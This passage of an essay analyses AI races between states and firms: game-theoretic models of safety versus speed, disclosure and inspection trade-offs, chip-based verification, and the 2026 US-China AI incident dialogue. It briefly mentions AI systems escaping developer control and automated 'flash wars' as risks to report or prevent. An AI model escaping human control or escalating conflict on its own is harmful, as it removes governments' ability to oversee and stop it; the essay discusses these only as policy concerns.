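Ignorance is the safest condition in both races. In the first, a team that gave up 0.1 of its safety would raise its chance of winning by about 5 percentage points. But it would also add a 10% chance of disaster to the half of cases it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to give up any safety.

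If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. If the teams also know each other's capability, the danger depends on the gap between them. Even two very capable teams will cut back on safety if they learn they are almost level.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck to this model. Two states compete for a dangerous military technology, and the one with the lower score can still win:

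chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead))

A state's lead is its score minus its rival's, and m is the race's decisiveness, meaning how reliably the state with the higher score wins. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if m is 1 and 98% of the time if m is 20.

When the state with the better score always wins and both states know both capabilities, the leader's safety is the gap in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.9, a gap of 0.09 leads to a 90% chance of disaster and a gap of 0.45 to a 50% chance. If the gap is 0.9 or more, the state that is behind wouldn't benefit from taking risks to catch up, and the leader can be completely safe.

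Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that ignorance is never more dangerous than private knowledge. Whether public knowledge is safer than private knowledge depends on decisiveness (m). In their main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9, private knowledge was the most dangerous condition when m was below about 6, and public knowledge was the most dangerous above that. They therefore recommend openness early in a technology's development, when luck matters most, and consider it more dangerous near the end.

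In 2023 they thought AI was still at an early stage and cited experts who expected human-level AI to take decades. AI has since advanced much faster, and developers now improve their models fairly reliably by adding data and computing power. This suggests a more decisive race, in which two rivals who learned they were close might both become more reckless.

Their historical cases give the model some support. Before October 1957, President Eisenhower was in no hurry to launch a satellite. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik that month, he made the American programme a priority, and the United States launched its first satellite within four months. South Africa, by contrast, secretly assembled a nuclear weapon in 1979 and built five more by 1990 without setting off a race, because other countries didn't know how far its programme had advanced.

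The missile race fits less well. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented the race by proving how few missiles it had. But the United States learned this in 1961, when it had only about 40 missiles itself, and still built more than 1,000 by 1965.

Both models measure the risk of a technological disaster, not war, since no team or state in them can attack another. Their results therefore don't contradict the earlier bargaining example, in which the danger of war disappeared once both sides knew whether A's weapon worked. The same disclosure could make a war less likely and an accident more likely. The risk of an accident could also give rivals a reason to attack, if they thought the leader was about to lose control of its AI.

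In the race and bargaining models, hidden strength is more dangerous than shared ignorance. But all of these models rest on the assumption that ignorant rivals agree about the odds, and real governments may not.

### Whether to hurry through the uncertain years

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argued in a chapter of the 2025 Perry World House collection that states might be safer getting through the uncertainty about AI quickly. She thinks the greatest danger lies in the long, ambiguous period before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, when states know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are to it. A longer period gives them more chances to misjudge each other.

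Kreps also expects AGI to help prevent wars once it exists. Governments could use it to simulate crises and predict, for example, how a blockade would affect an opponent's domestic politics or whether sanctions would provoke retaliation. She imagines governments and companies running separate simulations with common rules for testing and for presenting results. If rival leaders received similar forecasts, they would be less likely to misread each other.

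A shared simulation could make bargaining easier when two governments interpret the same evidence differently, because both might trust a simulation they had tested. It would help less when a government is hiding its strength, because that government would have no reason to enter a secret weapon into the simulation.

The case for developing AGI faster is weaker. Suppose the ambiguous period lasts 20 years and carries a 2% chance of war each year. The total chance of war is then 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%. If faster development shortened the period to five years and the annual risk stayed the same, the total would fall to 10%. But if the rush raised the annual risk to 8%, the total would be 34%. In this example, faster development reduces the total risk only if the annual risk rises less than about fourfold, and only if the danger ends when AGI arrives.

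Kreps's historical comparison also supports her argument less than it seems to. She attributes the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 to deep uncertainty between the superpowers. But by the time of the Cuban crisis, both sides knew that the United States was ahead in missiles, and that knowledge may have contributed to the crisis.

In the same collection, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues that the speed of the competition is the danger. His evidence comes mainly from companies. In 2023, developers sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers a few days to a few weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stated in their policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Brundage accepts that companies had become more practised at testing but points out that they were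 still releasing models with known or easily discoverable faults.

He expects governments under similar pressure to cut corners too. One result could be a "flash war" between automated systems that nobody can stop in time. He also notes that the Cold War superpowers had years to develop deterrence, talks and crisis procedures, while AI can change the situation within months.

Kreps and Brundage disagree more about speed than about disclosure. Kreps wants rivals to see test results, the scale of training and energy use, but not designs or data. She admits that a state that opens up may be at a disadvantage if its rival doesn't. Brundage wants common safety standards and a way for outsiders to check that they are met. Competitive pressure makes both kinds of openness harder, which supports Brundage's position, because a fast, secret race would have the dangers that each of them fears.

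Kreps may also get the shorter period whether or not anyone chooses it. She put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, whereas Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. METR's later measurements make her estimate look too long, but they do not show that rivals can judge each other's strength any better.

### What inspectors would have to see

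Rivals have good reason to doubt each other's claims, so disclosure usually needs some form of checking. Brundage describes the main difficulty as gaining enough access to detect cheating without exposing a state's legitimate secrets. An inspector who sees a lot may learn how to attack. Brundage draws on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), which argues that this trade-off explains why states so seldom agree to limit their weapons.

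Suppose A and B would each save 8 by ending an arms race. To prevent cheating, they need monitoring that catches about 60% of secret programmes. But for every 10 percentage points of detection, B's inspectors learn enough about A's forces to raise B's chance of winning a war by 0.02, which is worth 2 in a dispute over something worth 100. A would therefore lose 12 from inspections and save only 8, so it refuses. If the inspectors could catch as many programmes while learning half as much about A's forces, A would lose only 6 and might agree.

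If A and B inspected each other, the effects on their odds of winning would cancel out, but each would learn how to launch a better surprise attack. In the earlier dispute over 100, A and B could no longer settle once attacking first added 0.10 to either side's chance of winning. Saddam Hussein faced a similar problem when he kept inspectors out because he feared Iran.

AI is an especially hard case for arms control. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe identify two features of a technology that affect whether states can control it. One is how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The other is how widely the technology is built into both the economy and the armed forces, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors will see. Arms control is hardest when military and civilian uses look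 alike and the technology is widely built into both sectors.

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in this "dead zone" in their chapter for Perry World House. Nuclear weapons programmes need distinctive plants with few other uses, whereas a bank and an army can use the same AI model. To be sure what a data centre was doing, an inspector might need to see the model, its training data and its instructions, which is most of what a spy would want to steal.

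One proposal is to make military AI easier to recognise instead of limiting AI itself. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would set standards for military systems, such as watermarks that others can check, separate hardware or particular safety procedures. Companies' reasons to join would include higher prices from governments and access to markets that would otherwise exclude them.

This could reduce accidental alarm, for instance by showing that a new data centre belongs to a cloud business. It would be less useful against a state that wants to deceive, because a system without a military mark could still be military. The cartel would still need a way to find armed forces that use unmarked models, which brings back the problem of access.

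Brundage argues that the United States and China might each benefit if the other protected its best AI from theft, because neither wants terrorists or smaller states to get it. But stronger security would also keep out spies, and spying is currently one of the few ways a government can check what its rival has. Two states that secured their laboratories without agreeing on inspections could end up more afraid of each other.

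### Checking through hardware

Some researchers hope that part of the inspector's work could be automated with computer chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the 2025 proposal for proving that a model lacks a dangerous ability, would put an extra processor next to each AI chip. This processor would check the work passing through the chip against rules that both states had agreed on. A sealed case would protect the processor from tampering. The other state would receive only the result, such as confirmation that a training run had stayed below a certain size, and would not see the model.

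In the example above, this would reduce what A loses through inspection without reducing what B can detect. It could also reassure companies worried about their trade secrets.

Rules about quantities, such as how much computing a project used, are the easiest to check. A rule against training AI for war would require the processor to recognise military work, which human experts often can't do. A rule against dangerous abilities would be hard to check because there are no reliable tests for them.

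A state could also avoid the hardware by doing secret work on some of the millions of AI chips already in use, which were not designed for this purpose. Brundage warns that China may make more of its own chips. The United States and China might then have different hardware, and each would have to trust guarantees built into chips that the other had designed. Each would have good reason to check those chips for hidden access by the other.

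Chips that escape monitoring could matter more as algorithms improve. If researchers halved the computing power needed for a given model each year, a secret data centre with an eighth of the necessary power would be large enough after three years without adding any chips.

Hardware guarantees also cover only the AI itself, but the danger may come from something AI has helped to design. If researchers use a permitted model to design a better submarine detector, for example, the chips can't show whether the navy has built it.

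### The US-China dialogue of 2026

The United States and China have begun with a much less ambitious step. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, and American officials proposed a dialogue through which the two countries could notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Bessent described the aim as "moving from opaque to more transparency". China's commerce ministry called the AI talks held during that round of trade negotiations the first of their kind, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

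Presidents Trump and Xi endorsed the idea at the White House later that month. They agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The two governments published nearly the same text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the versions side by side. The American version uses "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI, where the Chinese version uses "AI". The next exchange is due "by November" in the American version and "in November" in the Chinese one.

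Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classifies these steps as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary measures, such as notifications and hotlines, that reduce opacity without limiting weapons. Lonergan doesn't consider the agreement arms control because it doesn't restrain either country's AI, change which country is ahead, or provide for verification or enforcement.

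China says it supports talks with the United States, but its aims are broader. In its account of the September meeting, China called for AI to remain under human control, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi repeated the call a month later. According to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), he also wanted the two countries to discuss rules that could apply worldwide. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson supported further talks with Washington but said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. Lonergan adds that China worries that AI threatens the Communist Party's rule as well as international security.

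The Chinese commentary account Yuyuan Tantian gave more detail about Beijing's aims in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, citing people on the Chinese side of the negotiations. They wanted the November session to discuss what counts as a major risk and which kinds of AI behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They also wanted rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens to a country that doesn't comply. Penalties for not complying would go beyond a voluntary measure.

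Bessent had more modest plans, saying in a 10 November speech that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still didn't specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

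It is unconfirmed whether the November session took place. Trump and Xi did meet in Shenzhen on 19 November, but that was not the working session they had promised. The Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) records Xi's call for the two countries to prevent AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, and Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". Five days after the meeting, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as scheduled for November.

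The incident channel may also omit the information rivals most want. It would clearly cover an AI system that escapes its developer's control, but probably not the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December, because the models did what researchers had asked. A foreign government might still find that discovery more alarming than most accidents.

### What rivals could learn from each other

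A warning channel is most useful when something looks like an attack and a government has to decide quickly whether it is one. In the earlier example, a government believed after an alarm that there was a 27% chance of attack. Because it feared an unknown weapon, it would strike if it put that chance above 17%.

Suppose the rival now says through the channel that it isn't attacking. If this is true, it manages to send the message in time in 95% of cases. If it is attacking, it sends the same message half the time as a trick. The chance of attack falls to:

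(0.27 × 0.50) / (0.27 × 0.50 + 0.73 × 0.95) = 16%

This is just low enough for the government to wait. If only one attacker in ten would send a false message, the chance would fall to 4%. If attackers sent the message as often as honest governments do, the chance would stay at 27%, and the channel would be useless. Agreeing in advance on what a report must contain, such as technical records of what a runaway AI system did, could make lying harder. But Brundage warns that a hotline may still be too slow for a flash war unless governments have prepared for one.

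Regular disclosure can also reduce doubt about whether a large project exists. Brundage suggests visits to research sites and advance notice of major new models, and governments can check what they are told against satellite images and chip sales. Disclosure could prevent some mistaken attacks, since in Debs and Monteiro's model better monitoring deters secret programmes and gives states less reason to attack on suspicion. It would reveal much less about small cyber teams or models that companies never release.

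Talks about definitions may help rivals who interpret the same evidence differently. If American and Chinese experts agreed on what counts as a dangerous test result, their governments would be less likely to draw opposite conclusions from the same result. The governments would still have to guess how a weapon would perform against an enemy trying to defeat it.

If the two countries exchanged testing methods, as Bessent proposed, but kept the results secret, better tests would help each understand its own models and strength, but not its rival's. That would move them from shared ignorance towards hidden strength, which is more dangerous. They could avoid this by sharing some results too, but Green and Long argue that a state is more willing to reveal a capability when it can replace what it gives away.

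Even complete and honest disclosure can't make a rival's promises binding, and it can cause the war it is meant to prevent. In the earlier example of preventive war, B attacked because it could expect 130 from fighting at once and at most 120 from waiting while A finished its weapon.

Now suppose both sides think the weapon has only an even chance of working and will find out next year. A can leave B as much as 80 next year if the weapon fails, but no more than 20 if it works. B can therefore get up to 100 this year and an average of 50 next year. The total of 150 is more than B expects from a war, so a peaceful deal is possible. If A opened its laboratory and proved that the weapon would work, B could again get no more than 120 from peace and would attack.
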